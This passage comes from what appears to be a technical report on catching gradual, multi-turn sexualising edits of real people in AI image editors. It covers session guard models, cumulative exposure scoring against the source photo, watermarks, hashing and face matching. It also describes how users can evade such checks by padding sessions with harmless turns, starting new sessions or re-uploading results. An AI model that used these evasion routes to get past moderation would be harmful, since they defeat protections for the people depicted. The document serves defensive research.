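The idea of tracking accumulated information is more useful. The system could record which garments have disappeared or become more revealing since the upload, rather than which facts a chatbot has disclosed. The existing software extracts names and facts from text replies, so it would find nothing in an image reply. The user's requests could partly fill the gap, but a request to shorten a garment doesn't specify how much it covered before. In the study of the Qwen app described earlier, most follow-up edits depended on something visible only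 in the latest image.

The compliance signal needs no images, but it would often come too late. With a six-turn window, it can't give a reliable slope until at least six turns after refusals start to fall, and a chain of clothing edits may take only three or four. A consent chain may also contain no refusals.

Reading the whole conversation should help most when the user has revealed something important earlier, as in the Reuters test where a reporter told Grok about a colleague's distress. A check that read the transcript would have had that information at every later turn, even when the newest request didn't mention it.

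For everything else, the check must also receive the pictures. The *MTEdit* benchmark of Chen and colleagues gives an AI judge nearly the right material: the source photo, four instructions and four results, in order. The judge must rate each turn using only what was available by then, as a live check would. But it rates editing quality, and it normally compares each result with the previous image. A safety check built the same way would need to compare each result with the source photo instead.

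### Guard models that take several images

The closest published test to an image-session check is in *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies picture stories in which every panel looks ordinary but the sequence conveys hatred of a group. A small Gemini model sits between the user and the image generator and rereads all the requests so far before each new picture. If the user uploaded the first image, the model also receives that image again at every turn.

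With an uploaded first image, the monitor caught 92.6% of 969 hateful stories and flagged none of 990 harmless ones. With requests alone, it caught 97.3% of 110 hateful stories and wrongly flagged 1.8% of 110 harmless ones. The harmless stories had similar characters and settings but no hostile meaning, so the monitor couldn't tell them apart by subject alone. The larger sample is less varied than its size suggests, because it consists of 55 stories in two languages and three visual styles from three image generators.

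This result supports keeping the source photo available throughout a session, but the same monitor would probably do worse on edit chains. The requests for a picture story describe each scene, and the hateful point often appears as a written remark, which an edit chain may not contain. The test also counts a block on the final request as a success because the story stays incomplete, whereas a user making an edit chain would already have every earlier picture.

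Detection was harder from the finished pictures alone. The same Gemini model caught 67.5% of the hateful stories when it received the panels together and judged them directly. When it had to describe each panel before judging the story, it caught 76.6%, with no false positives. A check on clothing edits could likewise have a model list what the person is wearing in the source photo and in each result before it decides.

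A guard model that accepts several images may still fail to connect them. Llama Guard 4, Meta's later moderation model, takes multiple images, but Leng and colleagues found that it caught only 1.4% of the hateful stories.

A guard model trained for such conversations can do much better. In *LLaVAShield*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained one to judge conversations in which users send pictures and an assistant replies in text. On 330 test conversations, it caught 91.8% of those where the user's side was unsafe and raised no false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe cases caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 95.7%, compared with 75.5% for GPT-5-mini and 14.2% for Llama Guard 4.

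The absence of false alarms is limited evidence that the guard can tell an attack from a similar harmless session. The safe conversations came from a different dataset from the unsafe ones, and almost every other model in the comparison also avoided false alarms, including some that caught very few unsafe cases. Huang and colleagues provide better evidence that training helps a guard catch attacks.

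Their model judges a conversation against a written list of rules, which would also suit image editors. Huang and colleagues took 50 conversations that both their model and GPT-5-mini had flagged, and removed the violated rules from the list. Their model, whose training data had included examples with rules removed, then accepted all 50, while GPT-5-mini still flagged the user's side in 30% of them. A provider whose rules on swimwear and underwear differ between countries could use such a model without retraining it for each country.

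Qwen3Guard ranks text chats almost perfectly, but it might not work on editing sessions. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) found that moderation models often fail when the same kind of harm appears in an unfamiliar format, such as a log of an AI agent's actions. Retraining the smallest version of Qwen3Guard on 1,000 cases, each presented in several formats, raised its F1 score on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats by an average of 45 points. These formats were all text, and a session full of pictures differs more from a text chat than they do.

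### Padding, delay and new sessions

A user might hide risky requests among many harmless ones. Mishra and colleagues tested this in a larger version of their benchmark by surrounding a harmful request with long harmless turns. The weighted average of the signals failed on these sessions, with an AUROC of 0.255, while Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard both scored 1.000 by reading the full transcript. Eight turns is a short conversation for a modern model, so this result is weak evidence about a session with a hundred edits. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes a detector for longer text conversations, which can update its risk score at each turn and raise an alarm before the end.

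The effect of harmless turns on a running score depends on where they fall. In the invented example, fifty opening turns with a risk of 0.05 each would leave the score at zero, and the alarm would still come on the fourth risky edit. If the score could fall below zero, those turns would lower it to −7.5, and the user could make many risky edits before it recovered. Harmless turns between the risky edits are more of a problem, because each would subtract 0.15. With one after each of the first three risky edits, the score would end at 0.45, well below the alarm level.

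When a check scores requests, a harmless edit can cancel out an earlier risky one, even though changing the background, for example, doesn't put clothing back on the person. A score based on how much the picture differs from the source photo would stay high after the background change.

Rereading also takes time and money. A model that rereads the whole conversation at each of *n* turns processes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 turns, or 36 for an eight-turn session. Mishra and colleagues put the cost of a single GPT-4o-mini reading of an eight-turn session at about $0.0003 and the delay at one to three seconds, and they rule it out for routine use. That seems too pessimistic for image editing. Reading a million such sessions once would cost about $300, and rereading them at every turn about $1,350. Including the pictures would cost more, but the provider already pays to generate them. The check could also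 run during the edit, so the user would wait only if the check took longer.

Running scores also aren't always faster. On an ordinary processor, calculating the three signals took 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn session, while Llama Guard 3 processed the whole transcript in 84 milliseconds. In a 128-turn session, the signals took 1.7 seconds per turn because the software recalculated them from the growing history. CRA-Net itself took only about two milliseconds for the whole session, so storing earlier results could remove most of the delay.

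A new session is a more serious problem for both designs. If the user in the example saves the third picture and uploads it to a new session, the transcript is empty and the running score returns to zero. The fourth edit then raises the score only to 0.30. Interfaces that send only an image and an instruction have this problem with every request, because they never include the earlier conversation.

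A provider could keep the running score across sessions on the same account without face recognition. The score would need to fade with time, or a frequent user's ordinary edits would eventually trigger an alarm. Someone who switched to another account would still start from zero, as would a stranger who found the third picture online and kept editing it.

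## Can comparing each result with the original photo catch the drift?

In principle, comparing each result with the original photo can catch the drift, because it measures the total change even when a user splits that change into small steps. The hard part is measuring exposure reliably. No published study appears to have tested how well this check works on clothing edits of real people, so the evidence comes from related research on nudity detection, edit quality and image moderation.

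### Three tests on one score

Let s_0 be the exposure score of the source photo and s_t the score of the result after edit t. A provider can flag a result in three ways, each with its own threshold:

- Absolute test: s_t ≥ A
- Stepwise test: s_t − s_(t−1) ≥ d
- Cumulative test: s_t − s_0 ≥ D

In this invented chain, A is 0.70, d is 0.25 and D is 0.40.

| Picture | Score | Change from previous picture | Change from source photo | Cumulative test |
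|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source photo | 0.10 | – | – | – |
| Result of edit 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Passes |
| Result of edit 2 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.35 | Passes |
| Result of edit 3 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.48 | Stops |

The absolute and stepwise tests pass every edit, because no score reaches 0.70 and no step reaches 0.25. The cumulative test stops the third edit, even though that edit is the smallest of the three. A stricter stepwise test would not be a good substitute, because d would have to be 0.13 or lower to stop the third edit, and the test would then stop the first edit too.

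The user still has the first two results but can't get one that scores 0.50 or more, however many turns the session lasts. Harmless edits in between can lower a running score, but not this total. The work per turn also stays constant, because the system compares only two pictures.

Errors in scoring the source photo matter more than other errors because they affect every later comparison. If the model scored this photo at 0.20 instead of 0.10, the third edit would appear to add only 0.38 and would pass. The provider could reduce random error by scoring the source photo several times and averaging the results.

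### Pixels, body parts and skin

A pixel-by-pixel comparison of the two pictures is a poor measure of exposure. *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) used 648 AI-generated adults to test methods that protect photos against AI undressing. Two standard measures of pixel similarity correlated only weakly (−0.16 and −0.18) with a score for how well each method prevented nudity. These measures compared two edited versions of a picture, not an edit with its source photo, but the same problem would arise here because a new background changes most of the pixels, while a shorter skirt changes few.

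Nudity detectors look for particular body parts. The best known is the open-source NudeNet. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists NudeNet's F1 score on sexual images as 62.4%, compared with 89.0% for the paper's own model, which can read a written policy. NudeNet also detects much that few people would call nudity. In a test in *ScaleErasure* (2026), armpits and bellies made up about 65% of its 1,042 detections in images from an unmodified generator.

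Those detections are a nuisance for an absolute limit, but they could help a cumulative test. An edit from office clothes to swimwear uncovers the belly and armpits, long before any later edit uncovers something intimate. A provider could give each body part a weight and add up the weights of those that have become visible since the upload. This test could still fail on wet or sheer clothing, because a detector of bare body parts may miss those that show through fabric.

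Another method divides the person into regions and measures how much of the visible area is bare skin. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) defines the ratio as

skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face + clothes + hair)

where each term is an area in pixels. The numerator leaves out the face so that an ordinary portrait doesn't score highly. The ratio changes gradually, which suits a cumulative test, but it can't distinguish a bikini from underwear of the same cut. If the software labels a sheer dress as clothing, the ratio doesn't rise at all when an edit makes an opaque dress transparent.

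Qiwei and colleagues combine the two methods. Their sexualisation score adds the skin ratio to a value that is 1 if NudeNet detects any of the body parts it looks for and 0 otherwise, so the score runs from 0 to 2. This makes sense for deciding whether an attempt to undress someone succeeded, but it is less suitable for tracking drift because half of the scale is a single jump.

Classifiers with a few broad levels have a similar weakness. *Bias at the End of the Score* also uses a model that sorts images into neutral, low, medium and high. If a provider spaced those levels evenly from 0 to 1, each level up would add 0.33. With D at 0.40, an edit chain could rise one level, but not two, without triggering the test.

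Researchers' tests of these tools also don't show how well they handle borderline images. *D-Scope* (2026), which looks for signals of nudity inside image generators, includes swimwear and sports clothing among its harder harmless examples, but its evaluation left out images that human labellers marked as uncertain. Leaving them out is reasonable for a test with two possible answers, but an edit chain may consist largely of such images.

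### Asking a model to compare two pictures

A vision-language model, which reads both images and text, could compare the source photo with the newest result and report any garment that has been removed, shortened or made more transparent. Unlike the skin ratio, it could distinguish underwear from swimwear and recognise sheer fabric. It could also detect the removal of a headscarf.

*MT-EditFlow* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings that these models reason poorly about space, report objects and attributes that aren't there, and miss subtle changes in pixels. Fabric that becomes slightly thinner with each edit is one such subtle change. Comparing the result with the source photo should help, because the accumulated difference is easier to see than the difference made by the latest edit.

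When Huang and colleagues had a Qwen model judging edits write out its analysis before scoring, its scores became less biased but varied more between runs. Averaging several runs would reduce the variation but take more time, so a provider could do this only for results close to the threshold.

Some systems measure the direction of a change with CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in the same space. *Copying As Defense* (2026), another study of protecting photos from edits, uses a measure of this kind:

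direction = cos(E(I_t) − E(I_0), T_after − T_before)

Here E turns the source photo I_0 and the result I_t into vectors, and T_before and T_after are the vectors for two descriptions. For a safety check, the first description could be of a person in ordinary clothes and the second of the same person in revealing clothes. A high value would mean the picture had moved towards the second description.

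The cosine measures only direction, so the system would also need the length of the change. Otherwise, one small edit could score as high as a whole chain. CLIP is also imprecise for this purpose because it represents the whole picture. In *BODYBENCH*, the similarity between a result and a text description of nudity had a correlation of −0.55 with the protection score. This measure did much better than pixel similarity, but pose, background and photographic style can also affect it.

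### Is it still the same person?

Exposure can rise because the user has replaced the woman in the photo with an invented model. The comparison then no longer measures how her image has changed, so the check must also determine whether the result still shows her.

Face-recognition software can help, but providers need to choose the similarity threshold carefully. *BODYBENCH* and *Copying As Defense* both use ArcFace, which converts faces into vectors and measures their similarity. In *BODYBENCH*, edits of unprotected photos averaged only 0.55 to 0.60 similarity, even though the edits were meant to leave the face alone. A provider that required 0.70 before treating two faces as the same would take many of those results for a different person and wrongly clear them.

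A vision-language model can also judge whether two images show the same person. *MIRAGE* (2026), also about protecting photos, instructs a Gemini model to do this while ignoring pose, crop, lighting, background and changes of clothing. The model can answer "yes", "no" or "impossible to tell". A safety check could use nearly the same instruction, but it would need a rule for cases where the model can't tell.

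The safer rule is to assume that the result shows the same person as the original photo unless there is good evidence otherwise, because it was made from that photo. If the check required proof of identity, it would skip the exposure test whenever face recognition failed. Such failures are more likely in long chains of edits, and according to *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing*, people can become much less recognisable after only a few turns. Face comparison also can't work when the face is out of frame, although a tattoo may still identify the person.

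### Quality judges already compare with the source photo

The judge in the UniSAFE benchmark receives almost the right inputs for a cumulative test. For a single edit, Lee and colleagues give it the original image, the edited image and the instruction, and ask it to describe the differences. However, it must base its verdict "primarily and decisively" on the edited image and use the original only to identify what the edit added or altered.

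Under that rule, an already explicit photo remains a violation even if the edit changes only the background. The rule suits a benchmark that measures whether a model produces forbidden images, but it omits the comparison that a consent chain needs. For chains, the judge receives all four pictures but still decides from the last one. Lee and colleagues gave their human raters the same rule, so the close agreement between raters and judges doesn't show whether either can recognise cumulative change.

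Research on edit quality gives the source photo a larger role. *MT-EditFlow* trains editors with two scores at each turn. The first compares the new result with the previous one to measure whether the editor followed the latest instruction. The second compares the new result with the source photo to measure whether the rest of the picture has stayed the same. Huang and colleagues call a turn-by-turn consistency score "not meaningful" because the previous picture may already differ greatly from the original. The same reasoning applies to exposure.

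Their consistency score excludes the regions that the user asked to edit, since a requested change is not an error. In a chain of clothing edits, those regions contain the evidence. To work as a safety check, the score should focus on changes to clothing and skin, whether or not the user asked for them.

In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) used yes-or-no questions to check whether an automated edit had worked. A model wrote about five questions for each picture, some about details that should have changed and some about details that should not have. The questions then went to a model that could see the edited picture. They covered concrete details because vision-language models are worse at judging abstract qualities, such as whether an image is safe.

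For clothing, the system could write its questions once, from the source photo, such as whether the jacket is still there, whether the sleeves still reach the wrists and whether the fabric is still opaque. The answers would show what had changed even if the exposure score missed it, but they would sometimes be wrong. Helbling and colleagues inspected the edits that had passed their automated check and rejected 23% of them.

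The table shows how each of these comparisons would have to change.

| Existing comparison | Pictures it uses | Change needed for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Editing judge of Lee and colleagues | Source and result | Base the verdict on what the edit exposed as well as on the result |
| Consistency score in *MT-EditFlow* | Source and result, outside the edited regions | Include the clothing that the user asked to change |
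| Consistency judge in *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* | Previous result and new result | Replace the previous result with the source photo |
| Yes-or-no questions of Helbling and colleagues | Result, with questions about the source | Ask about each garment |

Editors also make changes that nobody requested. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing*, researchers repeatedly told an editor to leave a picture unchanged, and the picture still drifted measurably at every turn. A provider could run the same test on ordinary photos of people and record how far their exposure scores move. D should be larger than nearly all of those changes, or the check would flag users for the editor's errors.

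### Guard models trained on edited pairs

Several research groups have used edited pairs to train or test guard models, but the models in these studies judge each picture separately.

Helbling and colleagues built 1,510 image pairs by editing unsafe images until they were safe, changing as little else as possible. They gave eight vision-language models a written policy and one picture at a time. The best model classified 73.0% of the pictures correctly. GPT-4o classified 63.1% correctly and caught only 39.2% of the unsafe ones. The most common mistake was to call both pictures in a pair safe.

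These results suggest that checks relying on small visual differences may be unreliable. The pairs cover nine kinds of harm, so the results don't show how well the models would do on clothing alone. A model might also do better if it saw both pictures together, because it could look for the difference rather than having to notice it unprompted.

Helbling and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 2 to 32 examples per class and found that adding safe, edited versions of the unsafe images improved performance on new images. With so little data, a classifier can easily learn something irrelevant, such as the setting. Including a safe and an unsafe image with the same setting prevents this.

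Piao and colleagues trained a larger guard model on edited pairs and tested it on 62 pairs under five policies, from one that allows everything to one that forbids a kiss. The model scored 49.43 overall, compared with 45.59 for the same method without edited pairs. They conclude that the pairs teach the model subtle boundaries, but the evidence for this is thin. The Qwen model they started from scored 48.68 before this training. The largest gain, about ten points, came under the policy that allows everything, where a model can improve just by flagging fewer images. Gains under the other four policies ranged from 0.7 to 2.8 points.

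Their emphasis on written policies is still useful, because A and D are policy choices that differ between companies and countries. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested guard models on 28 policy variants and found that existing models performed poorly when the rules changed, although targeted training helped. A guard for edit chains would need a policy that refers to two pictures, such as a ban on removing clothing the person wore in the source photo.

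The method of making pairs could also provide training data for such a guard without creating any new sexualised images. Researchers could take swimwear photos from models who had agreed to this use and have an editor add ordinary clothes. The clothed version would serve as the source photo and the swimwear version as the result. One risk is that the guard would learn to spot which picture is AI-generated, because the clothed picture would be artificial in the training data, while the revealing picture would be artificial in a real chain. Passing both pictures through the editor would weaken that clue.

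### Swimwear, groups and new camera angles

The cumulative test adds little when the source photo already shows swimwear. With both limits in force, a result must score below the lower of A and s_0 + D.

| Source photo | Score | Result must score below | Limit that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office clothes | 0.10 | 0.50 | Cumulative |
| Summer dress | 0.30 | 0.70 | Both |
| Swimwear | 0.60 | 0.70 | Absolute |

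The cumulative test adds protection only if the source photo scores below A − D, which is 0.30 here. If the source is a beach photo, the person in it gets no more protection than an absolute limit provides, although she may object just as strongly to an edit that makes her swimsuit smaller. The same problem arises when a user uploads an intermediate result as a new source photo.

A provider could shrink the allowance as the starting score rises, for example by setting D to half the distance between s_0 and A. The office photo would then have an allowance of 0.30, and the swimwear photo one of 0.05. An allowance that small might be no larger than the scoring error, so for photos like the swimwear one, comparing garments would probably work better than comparing scores.

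Photos of several people need a separate score for each person. Suppose four colleagues each score 0.10 and an edit raises one of them to 0.58. The average rises by only 0.12, so a test on the average misses the change. A test on the highest score can also miss an edit. If one person in a holiday photo already wears swimwear and scores 0.60, someone else can go from 0.10 to 0.58 without changing the maximum.

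The system therefore has to match people between the two pictures and test the largest individual increase. It should match them by face. If an edit puts one woman's face on the body of another who is wearing swimwear, matching by position would show little change in exposure, even though the first woman now appears much more exposed. A person added by the edit has no earlier score, so only the absolute limit can apply unless the provider assigns a starting value.

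A new camera angle can raise the score even when the clothes stay the same. If a picture of a woman in a T-shirt and shorts is cropped at the waist, her arms might make up 12 of 47 units of visible area, a skin ratio of 0.26. In a full-length picture, her legs are visible too, and the ratio might be 40 of 100, or 0.40. That increase of 0.14 would use up about a third of an allowance of 0.40, although no clothing was removed. Comparing only the body parts visible in both pictures avoids this error.

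Comparing each result with the original photo doesn't help when the original is a head-and-shoulders portrait, because it doesn't show what the person was wearing below the frame. If the user asks for a full-length version, the editor has to invent the rest. A cautious provider could assume that ordinary clothes covered the hidden parts, and treat an invented bikini as an increase in exposure. That assumption will sometimes be wrong, but the portrait contains no evidence that the person chose to be seen in swimwear.

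Pose changes can cause the opposite error, a missed detection, because an edit can put a fully dressed person in a sexual position without increasing the amount of visible skin. Nudity detectors and skin ratios are not designed to detect this. A vision-language model could, if its instructions covered posture and framing as well as clothes.

### What a proper test would require

Yang and colleagues point out that little work on moderation considers an edit's input image, instruction and outcome together. A direct test of comparing each result with the original photo would need chains of edits that include every intermediate picture. Like a test of whole-conversation checks, it would also need matching harmless chains and should report the most revealing picture released.

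Testing on images of synthetic people would avoid exposing anyone to harm, and *BODYBENCH* shows that researchers can systematically vary those people's gender, nationality and setting. But all of its source images were generated from a description of someone standing in a long-sleeved shirt and jeans. That is the easiest starting point for a cumulative test, because the score has plenty of room to rise and the whole body is in view. A harder set would include portraits, groups and beach photos. To learn whether the results hold for real photographs, researchers could work with adult volunteers who agree to specific clothing edits, and end each chain of edits at ordinary swimwear.

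## Can the depicted person be tracked across sessions, and should they be?

When a user starts a new session, a provider can still recover much of the earlier history, often by recognising the picture instead of the person. Face recognition would catch more, but searching across all users produces many false matches and means processing the faces of people who never agreed to it.

When a user saves a result and uploads it in a new session, the system loses the conversation and the source photo. In the invented chain from the previous section, re-uploading the second result would raise the baseline from 0.10 to 0.45, and only the absolute limit of 0.70 would remain to stop further edits.

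A user may re-upload an edited picture without meaning to hide its history. People save a picture and return to it the next day, or receive it from someone else. Re-uploading is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, and the provider's task is to find out whether the uploaded picture was edited earlier. The table lists the main methods, from least to most intrusive.

| Method | What it links | What breaks the link | What the provider stores |
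|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance metadata | A file and its recorded history | Screenshots, or software that strips metadata | Nothing, if the file carries the history |
| Invisible watermark | A picture and the generator that made it | Regenerating the picture with another model | Nothing, unless the mark points to a record |
| Perceptual hash | A re-uploaded picture and an earlier copy | Crops, flips and colour shifts | A short code for each picture |
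| Account history | One user's edits | A second account, or use without a login | Codes and counts for each account |
| Face embedding | Different pictures of one person | Hidden or altered faces, and lookalikes | A face template for each person shown |

### Marks that travel with the picture

C2PA, an industry standard for provenance, attaches signed metadata to a file. The metadata can list the earlier images that went into a picture, so an edited image could in principle carry a reference to its source photo. But Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind point out in *SynthID-Image* that software often strips metadata by accident and that anyone can remove it. Taking a screenshot, for example, creates a copy without the metadata.

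Google's SynthID hides a watermark in an image's pixels, and by October 2025 Google had used it to mark more than ten billion images and video frames. OpenAI now adds C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark to pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.5, but its system card does not describe using either to link a re-uploaded picture to its history.

SynthID's detector first determines whether a picture contains the mark. The mark can also carry a payload, a hidden string of bits. The version Google offers to partners holds 136 bits, more than enough to give every image its own number. However, Gowal and colleagues describe using the payload only to distinguish between models, users and business customers. A mark used that way shows which generator made a picture, but not which source photo it came from.

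If an upload carries the provider's own mark, the provider knows that it isn't an untouched photo and can allow less additional exposure in later edits. The provider still doesn't know what the person was originally wearing, and most marked uploads are probably harmless.

The payload could also carry the missing baseline, which is the source photo's exposure score. Seven bits can represent 128 values, enough for a score to two decimal places. An editor could write this score into every result and read it back when someone uploads that result again. In the example, it would then compare the next edit with 0.10 instead of 0.45, without keeping a database or recognising anyone. No provider appears to have announced such a system.

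A short message would also be more reliable than a long one. After a range of common changes to the image, Gowal and colleagues' detector read 99.59% of payload bits correctly. If errors were independent, it would read all 136 bits correctly about 57% of the time and a seven-bit message about 97% of the time. Repeating the seven bits within the payload would raise the 97% further.

AI editing damages watermarks more than compression or cropping does. In *EditTrack*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put a different watermark, WAM, into photos and edited them with five AI models. The watermark identified only about two thirds of the edited photos and failed completely on those edited by one of the models.

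This is less damaging for edit chains than it sounds, because the editor can read the old mark before changing the picture and write a new one afterwards. The mark only has to survive between sessions. The link breaks if the user runs the picture through another company's editor in the meantime, unless the two companies can read each other's marks and payloads.

### Recognising the same picture again

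A perceptual hash is a short code that stays nearly the same when a picture changes slightly. *MONET (2026)*, which describes a large image dataset, used one to find duplicates. The software converts each picture to greyscale, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels and keeps only the coarsest patterns of light and dark. It then produces a 64-bit code by recording whether each of 64 values is above or below the median.

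The number of bits that differ between two pictures' hash codes measures how different the pictures are. In *MONET*, pictures within two bits were visually indistinguishable copies. At four bits, matches were still versions of the same image, with slight differences in resolution or colour. At larger allowances, unrelated pictures with a similar layout began to match. The hash tolerated mild compression, resizing and small overlays, but not flips, crops or colour shifts.

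No published test appears to measure how many of the hash's bits a clothing edit changes. Since the hash ignores fine detail, a lower neckline might barely affect it, while replacing a dark coat with swimwear would probably change it a lot. A hash is therefore unreliable for matching an image from late in a series of edits directly with its source photo.

The provider can avoid that comparison by storing a hash of every result with a reference to the session that produced it. The re-uploaded picture then only has to match its earlier copy, and the record leads back to the source photo. Even a strict threshold should work for a picture that someone saved and uploaded unchanged.

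Matching cropped or flipped pictures calls for a learned fingerprint, which is a longer code produced by a neural network. *MONET* used one as a second pass. Someone can also defeat a hash on purpose. *Double Down on Defense (2026)* notes that changes too small to see can push a picture's code past the matching threshold.

A provider would also have to limit how many fingerprints it searches. Gowal and colleagues considered storing fingerprints of generated images and found that false matches increase with the size of the database. They conclude that providers would need retention rules, such as keeping fingerprints only for a set period. They also suggest combining fingerprints with watermarks, because the two fail in different ways.

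A provider with two pictures can use *EditTrack*, by Jiang and colleagues, to test whether one came from the other. The system writes an instruction describing the difference between them, then applies that instruction to both pictures with each editing model in its set. If one of those models made the suspicious picture, that model's outputs should closely resemble it. The system was right about 98.3% of the test pairs, and even with pairs of frames from the same video, it correctly ruled out an AI edit 98% of the time.

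A general vision-language model did much worse. When Jiang and colleagues showed a Qwen model both pictures and asked whether one was an edit of the other, it recognised only about 10% of the real edits. A provider that uses such a model to identify changes in clothing, which is a different task, shouldn't assume that the model can also tell whether one picture came from another.

With five candidate models, *EditTrack* needs ten new images for each pair, which is practical for a few suspicious pairs but not for searching a database. It also depends on knowing which model made the edit. A version that allowed for unknown models recognised 91% of edits by a model missing from its training data, but also flagged about 22% of unrelated pairs. The tests used single edits, so its performance on a picture several edits away from its source is unknown.

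### What one account can show

Within a single account, the provider has only a small set of pictures to search. For each recent source photo, it could store a fingerprint, the number of edits and the highest exposure score among the results. If the user uploaded the photo again, the provider would then match it to the existing record instead of starting a new one.

The first section described a complaint about 7,000 explicit images allegedly made from one photograph of a girl. If the man kept uploading that photograph, its hash would have linked the requests without face recognition. Face recognition would have been necessary only if he had switched to other photos of her.

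The CIR analysis of Grok requests recommends that platforms prioritise monitoring high-volume users with a history of sexualised requests, and that they review new accounts that make many such requests. Only six of the 20 most prolific accounts in its sample had joined X in 2025, so most were not created just to make these requests. This small sample suggests that account records would catch some repeat users.

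The records fail when a user opens a second account, although a payment requirement makes that harder. They also fail when there is no account. Grok's website required no login when CIR tested it in January, so a limit on X could not apply to the same user there.

### The arithmetic of face matching

Face-recognition software treats two faces as the same person's if the similarity between their embeddings, also called templates, passes a threshold. NIST, the US standards agency that tests such software, defines the false match rate in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) as how often two different people's faces pass that threshold.

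If each comparison in a search has a false match rate of *f*, a search against *N* faces of other people gives *N* × *f* false matches on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ, the same formula as for retries.

The table uses a false match rate of one in a million.

| Search | Stored faces | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
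|---|---|---|---|
| One account's recent uploads | 50 | 0.00005 | 0.005% |
| A small service | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| A large service | 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |

If people edited ten million photos a day, searching within accounts would produce about 500 false matches a day, while searching a million stored faces for each photo would produce about ten million.

A stricter threshold reduces false matches but misses more real ones. The million-face search would need a false match rate of one in 20 billion to have the same error rate as the account search. At a false match rate of one in a million, an algorithm ranked just above the middle in NIST's tests missed about 1.1% of true matches between border photos, according to Biometric Update. Edited pictures are likely to be harder to match, because editing often alters the face too.

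The simple formula also doesn't show differences between groups of people. For one algorithm, NIST found that searches for East Asian women returned a wrong person about 200 times as often as searches for eastern European women. The rate for West African women was 19 times that for eastern European women, even though the database held fewer than half as many West African women. With another algorithm, the difference was within a factor of three, so a provider could reduce the problem by choosing its algorithm carefully. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* adds that some search software does not work as a series of separate comparisons, so its error rate can be established only by testing it directly.

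A search within one account can also match the wrong person, because people often upload pictures of relatives. Grother, a NIST researcher, lists twins and siblings among the causes of high similarity scores between different people. The error rate for a family's account could be well above the one in 20,000 that the table implies.

Suppose the software confuses two sisters, one photographed at the office and the other at the beach. If the provider used the office photo as the baseline, the beach photo would look like the end of an edit chain. The same mistake can follow a correct match, because one woman may upload real photos of herself in both places. A face match doesn't show where a picture came from, so the provider would still need to check whether one photo was edited from the other.

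### Registries and permissions that already exist

StopNCII, a registry run by the British charity SWGfL, protects specific pictures. An adult worried about an intimate image creates a hash of it on their own device and submits only the hash. If a matching picture appears on a participating platform, the platform reviews it under its own rules. The registry protects two million images, according to UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*. Its partners include Meta, Reddit, Snap and X. Google announced in *Developing a new partnership to combat non-consensual intimate imagery on Search* that it would use the hashes to find and remove images from search results.

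Sources disagree about whether the registry works for pictures made with AI. Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* reports that it doesn't, while Hickman, in *Microsoft partners with StopNCII to tackle intimate imagery abuse*, reports that it covers deepfakes. Hashing itself doesn't require a real photograph. For edit chains, the larger limitation is that someone has to have a copy of a picture to register it. A woman whose photo a stranger has edited in private has no copy of the edited picture to submit, and a hash of one edited version may not match the next.

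The same method could protect source photos. A woman could register hashes of her public profile pictures, and an image editing tool could refuse to make the clothing more revealing in any upload that matched. This would require no face template, but it would cover only the photos she registered, and a tight crop could prevent a simple hash from matching.

YouTube's likeness detection searches for a person's face rather than a particular picture. To enrol, a person submits an official ID and a short video of their face, which YouTube uses to create a template. The system scans each newly uploaded video once for enrolled faces and shows possible matches to the person, who can request removal. YouTube opened it to all users over 18 in May 2026, according to Social Media Today's *YouTube expands likeness detection to all users over 18*, although it is still unavailable in some countries. Since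 August, an enrolled person's claim can block a video from view, and the uploader can dispute the claim by showing that the person consented (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*). YouTube added voice matching in September, according to Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*.

An image editor could not simply copy this design, because edits in a chatbot are usually private. YouTube can show a match to the enrolled person because the uploader is publishing the video anyway. Sending a private edit to the person it seems to show would expose the user's picture, sometimes to a stranger. The image editor would have to act on the match without sending it to anyone, for example by refusing clothing edits of that person. If a million people enrolled, each search would return one wrong person on average, by the same arithmetic as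 above.

Companies that make video generators have tried requiring a person's consent before generating videos of them. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a feature called cameo, which let users allow their likeness to appear in videos. At launch, OpenAI blocked videos of real people who had not opted in and restricted uploads of photos showing a realistic person. This is close to the strict default that the Integrity Institute proposed.

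Sora, however, has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), although The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reports that the company intends to bring it back. YouTube still uses a narrower form of permission, and may check that a real person is agreeing to an AI avatar of themselves. Neither system had to handle the main use of a photo editor, in which people routinely upload pictures of friends and family who have no account.

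### The faces of people who never signed up

The privacy objection mainly concerns those friends and relatives. To protect a woman who has never used the service, a provider would have to create a template of her face, keep it and compare it with later uploads. It would have to do the same for everyone else in its users' photos, nearly all of whom are in no danger. The resulting database could show who appears in whose pictures, which would make it valuable to stalkers, hackers and governments.

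In the EU, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing biometric data to identify a person uniquely, unless an exception applies. A template that software extracts from a photo to recognise someone is biometric data in this sense, but an ordinary photo is not. The exceptions include explicit consent and substantial public interest under a specific EU or national law. They do not include a company's legitimate interests, which can justify many other uses of personal data.

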